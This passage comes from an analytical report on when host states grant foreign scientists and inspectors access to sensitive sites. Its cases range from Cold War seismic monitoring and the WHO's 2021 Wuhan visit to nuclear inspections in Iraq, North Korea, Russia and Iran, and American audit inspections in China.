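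China delayed the international team's entry in early January 2021 because it hadn't finished approving their visas. The team arrived on 14 January, spent two weeks in quarantine and left on 10 February. It visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 3 February for about three and a half hours. One of the visitors, EcoHealth president Peter Daszak, knew the institute's work better than most outsiders, but he had also helped to fund it, which gave critics a reason to doubt his independence.

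At the institute, the visitors toured the high-containment laboratory and questioned managers and scientists about their research, safety practices and staff illnesses. The staff answered and gave presentations. The team did not audit the laboratory's records, as its leader, Peter Ben Embarek, acknowledged. Elsewhere in Wuhan, the team asked for the raw data on 174 early patients but received only summaries, according to team member Dominic Dwyer.

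The joint report rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" and covered the possibility in about 440 words, less than 1 per cent of its text. On the day it came out, the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the assessment had not been extensive enough. In a few hours of conversation, the team could learn only what the institute's staff told them, and it had no independent records to compare with their statements.

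In July 2021, Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of Wuhan laboratories. A Chinese vice-minister of health rejected the plan within a week. China faced no formal penalty, because it had never promised the WHO an audit. In June 2025, the WHO's advisory group reported that China still hadn't supplied the information it had requested about the laboratories' work and safety conditions.

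The South China Morning Post reported that China also responded by demanding that the United States open its own high-containment laboratories to investigators. The United States didn't take up the demand, which was a convenient way to change the subject but resembled the bargain that had put Soviet inspectors in Utah.

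## How has access fared in other scientific partnerships?

In July 1986, two years before American inspectors reached Votkinsk, the Soviet Union let American scientists set up instruments near its main nuclear test site. The scientists worked for a private environmental group, and no treaty backed their work. Later partnerships often gave Americans less access, even though they cost the United States far more. The table compares the 1986 case with three others.

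| Partnership | What the visitors wanted | What the host wanted | Foreigners on site | What stayed closed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American seismologists in Soviet Kazakhstan, from 1986 | To show that outsiders could verify a test ban | To show that it had stopped testing | A small American team at stations around the test site | The test site itself, and recordings of Soviet tests | The US government took over the American side in 1988 |
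| US aid to former Soviet weapons laboratories, from the early 1990s | To keep bomb material, germs and expertise away from buyers | Money and equipment | Visiting project staff | Military biological institutes and many nuclear sites | Russia ended most of it by 2015 |
| US-funded laboratories in Georgia and Kazakhstan, from the 2000s | To track diseases and secure dangerous strains | A modern public health laboratory | American scientists, at the host's invitation | Georgia refused an all-Russian inspection team | The hosts took over the costs |
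| US health staff in Beijing | Early news of outbreaks | Training and technical help | About 47 staff in 2017 and 14 by 2020 | Whatever Chinese officials chose not to share | The United States cut most of the posts |

### American seismologists near Semipalatinsk

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and its officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions at Semipalatinsk, their main test site, in Kazakhstan. The two countries had disagreed over inspections before. In 1962, according to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), President Kennedy wanted at least five or six visits a year to the places where suspicious tremors had occurred, while Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three.

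Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested in October 1985 that a credible outsider might check the Soviet claim. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, found three candidates. An international group of parliamentarians couldn't take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration wouldn't let the US Geological Survey participate. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that often sued the American government. On 28 May 1986, it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to build three earthquake-monitoring stations around each country's main test site, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

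Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who ran the project, first considered monitoring only the Nevada test site. He realised that nobody would fund a plan that seemed to favour the Soviet Union, and a colleague suggested covering both countries. In Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls that three foundations gave half a million dollars each soon after he returned from Moscow. The State Department neither endorsed nor opposed the trip. NRDC put its first-year costs at $2.4 million.

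The Americans reached Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that they did not have permission to go to the test site. Velikhov and Cochran then signed a memorandum agreeing that recording weapons tests was "not necessary" to the success of their research. The memorandum allowed the team to go to Karkaralinsk, a town about 180 kilometres from the test site.

Accounts differ on how much permission Velikhov had. He later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had objected to admitting the foreigners. When Gorbachev suggested dropping the plan, Velikhov supposedly replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." But in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997), Velikhov said that he had discussed the project with Gorbachev and the head of the armed forces beforehand and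 had permission.

The surviving documents make the project look less like a private venture. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) approved the work on 9 July, the day the team arrived in Kazakhstan. In it, the committee accepted a memo of 25 June from a group that included the defence minister and a deputy head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Velikhov may have had Gorbachev's informal approval before the committee gave formal permission.

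### What the seismologists could detect

An earthquake's signal is strongest at low frequencies, so a nuclear test during an earthquake can disappear in an ordinary recording but stand out once a seismologist filters out the slower vibrations. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, give an example from 1979. Instruments in Norway recorded a distant earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, while a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan appeared as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

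High-frequency seismic waves fade with distance, so stations close to the site could detect smaller explosions than stations abroad. NRDC expected its permanent instruments, in boreholes 300 feet deep, to register explosions of a few tons. Opponents of a test ban claimed that a country could muffle a test by a factor of 300 by setting it off in a huge cavern. A one-kiloton test muffled that much would still have shaken the ground as much as an unmuffled explosion of about 3.3 tons (1,000 ÷ 300), close to the smallest NRDC hoped to detect.

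But NRDC planned to install the borehole instruments only in January 1987. For most of the time they were monitoring the moratorium, the Americans had only surface instruments, which pick up more background noise. They had also arrived eleven months after the moratorium began. Their recordings were therefore good evidence that the Soviets held no sizeable test at Semipalatinsk from the summer of 1986, but they couldn't rule out very small tests, or tests of any size before the Americans arrived.

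Before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. Cochran had asked Gorbachev in person for permission to keep recording, without success. Soviet officials gave the same order before each test that year, so NRDC could warn reporters that a test was coming. One such warning appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon*.

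The United States was slower to admit Soviet seismologists, who reached Nevada two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan. They were due in November 1986 to help choose sites around the Nevada test site, but American officials wouldn't let them see the sites unless they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of an American device for measuring large explosions. Soviet officials replied that this was the wrong delegation for such a demonstration. According to Cochran, another reason for the restriction was that the seismologists didn't represent the Soviet government (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

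### Why the seismic project worked

The Soviet government needed a witness whom Americans would believe, since its own announcements wouldn't convince them. The Central Committee ordered an interview with Velikhov in Pravda and a television report from one of the stations. It wanted news coverage of the visit, which gave it a reason to keep the visitors there.

The access also exposed very little. From 180 kilometres away, a seismometer can detect an explosion and roughly measure its size, but it can't show how the bomb was built. The host didn't have to cover anything or clear a building. In 1987, when it had something to hide, it had the instruments switched off.

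The project had its clearest political effect in Congress. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop tests above one kiloton for a year, as long as the Soviet Union did too. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who worked on it, says in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even campaigners for a test ban had given the measure no chance. House and Senate negotiators dropped it that autumn, and Congress didn't force an end to American testing until 1992.

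The NRDC project's effect on the official talks is harder to judge. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, credit it with breaking a deadlock, though they work at the institute that supplied the Soviet seismologists. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two governments each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* traces the experiment to official talks in Geneva in 1987 about a 1974 treaty that limited tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan Library (1988) describes it as an American initiative. President Reagan had invited Soviet experts to watch a test in April 1986, before NRDC signed its agreement, so the official effort didn't begin with the private one.

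Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, argued that the administration had promoted on-site measurement to delay a complete ban. He quoted Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official under Reagan, who had written that time spent on such techniques would make a ban easier to "stave off". Cochran was campaigning for a ban, but Gaffney opposed one and had no reason to invent the motive.

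The seismic stations became part of the 1974 treaty's verification system. From 1988, the partners moved them away from the test site to a wider set of locations, and the US government paid the American share of the cost. The treaty's new protocol allowed the United States to take seismic measurements at two of those locations, Obninsk and Arti, and at a planned station at Novosibirsk.

This made access a right rather than a favour, but the Soviet Union held no more tests after the treaty came into force in December 1990. The informal programme offered more data than the treaty did. According to Cochran, it covered more stations and would record every Soviet test, while the protocol covered only the larger ones. Cochran also thought that recordings from inside the country would reduce the error in measuring a test's size to about 15 per cent. In 1974, a test measured at 150 kilotons from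 outside the country could have been anywhere from 75 to 300.

### Former Soviet weapons laboratories

After the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons laboratories had poorly guarded bomb material and scientists who might sell their skills. The United States wanted to keep both away from other buyers, and the laboratories needed money. Some of the officials involved already knew each other. Troy Wade, who took part in the American negotiations over the 1988 experiment, says in UNLV's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that the relationships formed through it were important after the collapse.

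The United States began funding joint research with former Soviet biological weapons institutes in 1994. It had spent $20 million by April 2000 and planned to spend $220 million more over the next four years, according to the Acronym Institute's *Report Highlights Downside of Helping ex-Soviet BW Centres*. American officials told Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that Iran and other countries had been trying harder since 1997 to get expertise and materials from these institutes.

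GAO's *Biological Weapons* records that Russia generally admitted Americans to the non-military institutes they funded but "consistently rebuffed" attempts to inspect its Defence Ministry's biological institutes. American and British teams had failed to reach the same sites under the 1992 agreement on reciprocal visits. In 2001, GAO found a similar gap in a State Department programme that paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The department had not been able to reach senior scientists at important Defence Ministry institutes, and it didn't know how many senior scientists there were or where they all worked.

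The access Russia did allow was useful. The non-military institutes had belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Visitors could see the buildings and meet people who had worked on weapons. They could check the research they were paying for, but they couldn't be sure what the same scientists did with the rest of their time. GAO warned that expanding the aid could help sustain secretive institutes that were still capable of military research.

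The Americans had more trouble getting access for nuclear security work, despite a much larger budget. By 2003, the US Defense and Energy Departments had committed more than $1.8 billion to securing Russian weapons sites of all kinds, according to GAO's *Additional Russian Cooperation Needed to Facilitate U.S. Efforts to Improve Security*. But GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* explains that Russia wouldn't give them the access they needed to design security improvements, check that contractors had installed them and confirm that they worked. As a result, the Americans couldn't help protect substantial portions of Russia's warheads and bomb material. They also couldn't enter many sites that stored dangerous pathogens.

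Russia said it was protecting its national security, which is plausible. An engineer designing a better fence has to learn where the old one is weak, how quickly the guards respond and what is inside, and a thief or an enemy would want the same information. The American seismologists in Kazakhstan had never needed to ask for information this sensitive.

The United States could have refused to pay until it got access, and at some sites it effectively did. But the material stayed badly protected while it withheld the money, which hurt the United States too. Even a donor with a large budget has less leverage when it needs the work done.

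Russia opened more nuclear sites after Presidents Bush and Putin agreed on a joint security programme in 2005. The main agreement behind the aid expired in 2013, and its narrower replacement left out the Russian Defence Ministry. At the end of 2014, with relations poor after its seizure of Crimea, Russia stopped most of the remaining nuclear security work. The following year it left the international science centre in Moscow that had paid its weapons scientists. By then, it could afford its own guards and researchers.

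### Laboratories in Georgia and Kazakhstan

The Lugar Center, near Georgia's capital, Tbilisi, is a public health laboratory that the United States paid for and Georgia owns. Civil.ge's *Foreign Experts* puts its cost at $100 million. According to the Georgian Foreign Ministry, construction began in 2004 under agreements including one between the two countries' defence departments on preventing the spread of biological weapons expertise. Georgia's National Center for Disease Control runs the laboratory, and the Georgian government has paid all its costs since 2018. A US Army medical research unit has also worked there.

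The partners had no public dispute over access. The demand for entry came from Russia, which had no part in the project and had fought a war with Georgia in 2008. In autumn 2018, Igor Kirillov, the commander of Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, claimed that illegal experiments at the laboratory had killed more than 73 people in 2015 and 2016. Amiran Gamkrelidze, the head of Georgia's disease control centre, called this "unimaginable falsehoods and slander", according to Agenda.ge's *International experts explore the activities of Lugar Center*.

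That July, before Kirillov spoke, Georgia had invited every member of the treaty banning biological weapons to visit the Lugar Center. The treaty has no inspectors, so some members voluntarily show each other their laboratories. A Georgian paper published by the United Nations lists earlier visits in France, Germany, Morocco and the Benelux countries. Twenty-three delegates came to the Lugar Center on 14 and 15 November 2018. Russia turned down its invitation and called the visit propaganda.

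Civil.ge reported that the visitors judged the laboratory to be open about its work. *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) is one outside expert's own account, which Georgia submitted to the treaty's members as a supplement to its official paper. Such a visit can show whether the rooms, equipment and staff fit a public health laboratory. But Georgia had almost four months to prepare, and a two-day tour couldn't establish what had happened there in 2015. Investigators would have needed patient records and death certificates to test Kirillov's claim.

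Russia complained that the visit hadn't been a comprehensive check, Agenda.ge reported. In May 2020, Russia demanded that Georgia let Russian experts into all the laboratory's buildings. Georgia invited the Russians to see for themselves (Caucasian Knot, *Georgia invites Russian experts to Lugar Lab*, 2020), but it rejected an all-Russian team. Gamkrelidze said that Moscow was "no longer calling the shots", according to Civil.ge's *NCDC Georgia*.

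Each government had proposed a visit on terms the other refused. Georgia wanted experts from other countries present as witnesses, because an all-Russian team could have reported whatever Moscow wanted. Russia may have expected a multinational group to protect its host. Georgia was still defending the laboratory in a statement the United Nations published in 2022.

Kazakhstan has a similar laboratory in Almaty, which the US Defense Department paid for and the Kazakh government owns and runs. The government has repeatedly denied Russian media claims that the laboratory serves the American military. During unrest in January 2022, Russian media reported rumours that intruders had seized it, and the health ministry denied those too. Kazakhstan's military alliance with Russia hasn't protected the laboratory from suspicion.

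In both countries, the American sponsor ended up with no power to grant access to the laboratories. Once a host country owns and pays for a laboratory, it decides who may visit. This control helps the host answer the charge that it is running a foreign base, but it also means that the United States can't settle a Russian accusation by offering access to a laboratory it paid for.

### American health staff in Beijing

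The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept an office in Beijing to work with Chinese health officials. The Americans wanted to hear about outbreaks early, and China wanted training and technical help. Staffing fell from about 47 people when President Trump took office in January 2017 to about 14 by early 2020, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*.

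Which CDC staff remained in China matters more than how many. Joe Biden claimed during the 2020 election campaign that Trump had left only four of 44 staff in place. Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, found that more remained than Biden said, but that no American staff were left to work on threats like the new coronavirus.

Linda Quick, an American doctor, worked inside China's disease control agency, advising a programme that trained Chinese specialists to investigate outbreaks. Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak* reported that she left in July 2019. KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020) reported that she had learned the American government would end her post that September.

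Quick's post was the closest in these four partnerships to the resident scientist's position. Someone in that post might have heard from former trainees about unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan before any public announcement. But like most resident scientists, she had no right to see patient records or laboratory samples.

In January 2020, the United States offered to send a CDC team to China. The Chinese government didn't admit one, although American experts joined a World Health Organization mission the following month. The refusal shows that years of cooperation had given the CDC no right to enter in an emergency. The CDC's office in China could still have been useful, because an adviser already in Beijing wouldn't have needed a new invitation.

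The United States gave up this access itself. China didn't expel Quick or ask the CDC to shrink its office. France's places in Wuhan may also have gone unfilled at least partly because of France's own decisions.

### Does partnership buy access?

All four partnerships gave foreigners access as a by-product of shared work. They could enter the places where they had work to do, for as long as both sides wanted the work to continue. Most had few rights beyond that. The American aid agreement with Russia also let Americans check how Russia used the equipment they supplied, but it didn't let them enter sites where they had supplied nothing. The seismologists had to switch off their instruments whenever the host asked.

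Access became a right only when governments wrote it into a treaty. The scientists had shown that the stations worked, and the protocol on nuclear tests then named two of the stations' locations. Scientific work can therefore help bring about a right of access by giving officials a tested arrangement to copy. But governments had to negotiate that right separately, and it was narrower than the access the scientists already had.

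Money explains part of the pattern. Russia opened its non-military biological institutes because they badly needed funds, and it ended the nuclear work once it could do without the aid. But $1.8 billion didn't secure access to the most sensitive sites, while an environmental group spent a few million dollars, mostly on its own staff and equipment, and got near a nuclear test site. Hosts will sell access to places they are already willing to show, but offering more money seems to make little difference elsewhere. The uranium purchase agreement was unusual in combining payment with access.

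Concern for its reputation can lead a host to grant access that money would not buy. Gorbachev wanted the world to believe in his moratorium on nuclear tests, and Georgia wanted to answer Kirillov's accusations. Both hosts chose what to show and when, so critics could point to gaps in each visit. A host's concern for its reputation can also stop being a reason to cooperate. The Soviet government lost much of its reason to publicise the seismic recordings once it resumed testing.

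Velikhov's role in the Soviet openings is good evidence for the value of personal trust. In 1987, he took three members of Congress and their American companions to a disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States claimed that the radar violated a treaty on missile defences and could direct a battle against incoming missiles. The visitors measured the spacing of its receivers and concluded that its wavelength was too long to direct such a battle. But the radar was too far inland to be a permitted early-warning radar, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation two years later. In 1989, Velikhov and Cochran arranged for American scientists to measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser. Von Hippel and colleagues report that a Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead's neutrons from up to 70 metres away.

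The visits depended on one adviser whom the Americans knew and Gorbachev listened to. No treaty required them. *The paradox of state strength (2009)* offers a reason why this worked so well in the 1980s. Soviet power was concentrated at the top, so outside scientists had few ways in, but the right contact could get a policy adopted. After 1989, outside scientists could campaign more freely but had less influence. Access that depends on a friendship with a ruler's adviser is therefore likely to end when the ruler or the adviser leaves office.

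The influence of security services best explains which sites stayed closed. A deputy head of the KGB signed the memo on the seismic stations, and American and Soviet intelligence agents took part in the 1988 experiment. The KGB also bugged the Moscow flat where von Hippel met the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1987 and sent Gorbachev a transcript, according to Von Hippel and Kurokawa. These services could tolerate foreigners they could watch. Places under direct military control, such as Russia's biological institutes, stayed shut whatever the Americans offered. American security officials likewise kept Soviet seismologists away from stations outside the Nevada test site. The cuts in Beijing are the exception, because no security service is known to have asked for them.

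The record of these partnerships is also lopsided. GAO examined the Russian programmes because Congress wanted to know what was wrong with them, and journalists looked into the CDC office and the Wuhan laboratory after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Successful projects are documented differently, and much of what is known about the seismic agreement comes from Cochran and von Hippel, who helped create it and are proud of it.

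Auditors and memoir writers pay little attention to partnerships that neither failed badly nor made history, so judging scientific cooperation by its scandals would overlook them. The Obninsk and Arti stations, for example, later joined a global earthquake-monitoring network and kept sending data for years with little public notice.

To find out how often partnership leads to access, a researcher would have to list agreements as governments and institutes sign them, before the outcomes are known, and then count the requests that hosts grant and refuse. The count would still miss visits that scientists never requested because they expected a refusal.

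## Why do some hosts keep their promise of access and others break it?

A treaty right of access is firmer than the informal arrangements that let scientists into Soviet and Russian laboratories, but governments have violated treaty rights too. Baker found that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control had no known major failures to detect violations. That record covers only the periods when inspectors had access. Iran abandoned one of those systems in 2021, and Russia stopped admitting inspectors under another in 2022.

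Hosts rarely break a promise of access. Almost every state without nuclear weapons still admits the IAEA, and only North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The four withdrawals and two lasting arrangements described here can be used to test explanations, but they don't show how often hosts break their promises.

### Iraq in 1998

The UN Security Council resolution that created UNSCOM also made lifting the embargo on Iraqi oil depend on disarmament. In early August 1998, UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, refused to certify that Iraq had disarmed. Two days later, Iraq stopped inspections of new sites, and on 31 October it halted the rest of UNSCOM's work without notice.

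Iraq backed down in mid-November, when American bombers were already in the air. A month later, Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams, and the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. Inspectors lost their cameras and sensors, and for nearly four years they made no visits apart from brief annual IAEA checks of some declared uranium.

Other governments kept up the embargo on Iraq, but this didn't bring the inspectors back. Iraq had reason to doubt that cooperation would end the embargo. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had said that her government disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq readmitted inspectors only in 2002, under threat of invasion.

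### North Korea in 2002 and 2009

In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site and monitored it with seals and cameras. In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the United States and its partners then suspended the oil shipments.

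North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart its reactor. Within ten days, its staff were cutting seals and disabling cameras, and the last inspectors left on 31 December. In January, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day's notice instead of the required three months. It argued that it had used up the other 89 days in 1993, when it announced a withdrawal and then suspended it. Inspectors lost sight of about 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

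Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new agreement that again offered fuel in exchange for a shutdown. In April 2009, the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea ended its cooperation with the IAEA the next day, and the inspectors left two days after that. The Security Council added sanctions only after North Korea tested a second bomb. The IAEA has since had to rely mainly on satellite images.

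### Russia and New START

New START let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting its sites from inspection. It argued that the flight bans and visa restrictions Western governments had imposed after it invaded Ukraine stopped its own inspectors from travelling. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could still come.

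In February 2023, Russia suspended the whole New START treaty and stopped sending data about its weapons. According to *The New START Treaty* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia cited American violations. Russia had long complained that the United States met the treaty's limits by not counting 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers it had converted. But in his speech announcing the suspension, President Putin spoke mainly about Western support for Ukraine.

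The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension, so Russia stopped carrying out its duties without giving notice or formally leaving. The United States called this legally invalid, withheld its own data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Revoking the visas had little effect because the inspectors weren't travelling anyway. There had been no inspections since the pandemic pause, although Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates their end to 2023. Both governments said they were still observing the limits on weapons.

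New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington did not formally respond, according to Sputnik's *US, Russia Need to Tackle 'Tough Obstacles' to Work Out Arms Control Treaty* (2026). According to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026), the United States wanted a new agreement that included China, which refused to join the talks. In late September, the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In October, Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit the following month (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026).

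### Iran from 2021 to the end of 2026

Iran reduced inspectors' access well before anyone bombed its nuclear sites. In 2018, the United States left a 2015 agreement that had limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, although the IAEA was reporting Iran's compliance. In December 2020, after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament ordered the government to cut access unless other countries eased sanctions. Iran gave the IAEA eight days' notice and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

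Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear facilities, but they lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that, as a result, the agency doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has. Iran also no longer told the agency about new facilities as soon as it decided to build them.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

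In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the strikes had missed. But according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran had not carried out the Cairo agreement, and it cancelled the agreement after the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution that month. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more.

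The United States and Iran came close to a diplomatic settlement that summer. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian outlet's Persian version of an IAEA report, records that Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June. The memorandum envisaged Iran diluting its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final deal. Three weeks later, Trump declared that the memorandum was over.

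By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not visit damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

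Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, blamed the attacks for the gap in inspectors' knowledge, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. That is a fair explanation for the bombed plants, where inspectors were working until the strikes began, but the strikes don't explain the restrictions Iran introduced in 2021. Eslami's claim that the IAEA had supervised all of Iran's nuclear facilities is also wrong, since Iran has never told the agency exactly where its fourth declared enrichment plant is.

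Other governments had few penalties left to threaten. In 2025, the Security Council had restored six earlier resolutions against Iran, and the United States and Israel had bombed it twice. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Russia and China can veto any new measures there. Iranian members of parliament had also registered bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Церковный's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (2026). Leaving requires three months' notice and would end the legal basis for most inspections.

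### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals, and under military rule each had started building a uranium enrichment plant outside international inspection. Their civilian presidents began visiting each other's plants in 1987. In July 1991, the two governments agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency to verify that they did. The agency sends inspectors from each country to examine the other's facilities. A second agreement that year brought in the IAEA, which works alongside them.

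Neither country has adopted the Additional Protocol. In 2004, Brazil protected its centrifuge technology at Resende by refusing to remove panels that hid the machines from inspectors. After months of negotiation, the IAEA accepted a view of the surrounding pipes and valves, which let inspectors track the uranium without seeing the centrifuges.

Argentina and Brazil's inspections of each other's nuclear sites have continued through economic crises and bad relations between presidents, including Jair Bolsonaro and Alberto Fernández from 2019 to 2022. They had an easier start than inspections in Iraq or North Korea because neither government was trying to keep a weapons programme when they signed the agreement. Brazil's president had publicly closed a secret nuclear test shaft in 1990.

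### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

China's admission of American audit inspectors is a harder test, because its government had refused them for years, citing secrecy law. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms, American and foreign, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers that record what the auditors checked, and interview the staff.

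Chinese officials said audit working papers might contain state secrets. Rules from 2009 required the papers to stay in China and Chinese regulators to lead any on-site inspection. A revised securities law, in force from March 2020, barred companies from giving securities records to foreign regulators without approval. The PCAOB could request papers for particular investigations under a 2013 agreement, but it couldn't carry out regular inspections.

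American penalties were too small to change this. In 2015, the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks paid $500,000 each to settle a case over papers they had withheld. In April 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had apparently invented about $310 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act without a recorded vote against it.

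The act turned a refusal of access into a countdown:

1. The PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting audit firms fully.
2. If so, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) identifies the listed companies that use those firms.
3. If a company is on the list for three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in its shares in the United States.

The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. More than 150 companies eventually appeared on the SEC's list, and the first bans were due in 2024. Congress was already considering shortening the limit to two years, and it did so at the end of 2022.

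In April 2022, Chinese regulators proposed dropping the rule that they must lead inspections. On 12 August, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later, the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB said the protocol allowed it to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, see complete working papers, keep the information it needed and interview staff directly. Inspectors could view some sensitive details, such as personal data, but not take them away.

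China's securities regulator gave a different account of the same protocol, saying that Chinese officials would provide the papers and take part in the interviews. Both accounts can be true, because an official can hand over a file without choosing or editing it. The departure of the state-owned companies probably made the agreement easier, since their auditors' papers were among the most likely to contain material China considered secret.

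More than 30 PCAOB staff carried out the first inspections in Hong Kong from September to November 2022. They spent nine weeks examining audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC Hong Kong. In December, the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access and withdrew its finding against China. Its reports the following May recorded serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it inspected. This is good evidence that the access was real, because a host staging a display would probably have shown the inspectors better work. But a deficient audit is one in which the auditor didn't collect enough evidence, and the company's accounts may still be accurate.

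The arrangement was still operating in October 2026. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Washington was examining the agreement more closely at the time. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side would not lower its inspection standards and that cooperation still depended on complete access. If China restricted access, the PCAOB could make a new finding and restart the countdown.

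### Testing four explanations

The table compares the cases on four possible explanations for lasting access: reciprocity, a credible penalty, the host's gain from being believed, and how little the inspectors see.

| Case | Reciprocal inspections | Penalty for refusing access | Host's gain from being believed | What inspectors could see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | No | Embargo and bombing, with no clear way to end them | Large, but Iraq also wanted to deter Iran | Almost any site | Ended in 1998 |
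| North Korea | No | Loss of aid; in 2002, the oil had already stopped | Small | One nuclear complex | Ended in 2002 and 2009 |
| Russia | Yes | Loss of data and inspections in the United States | Small during the war in Ukraine | Selected missiles, bombers and bases | Halted in 2022 |
| Iran | No | Sanctions and strikes, mostly already imposed | Reduced by the strikes | Declared nuclear facilities | Almost entirely closed |
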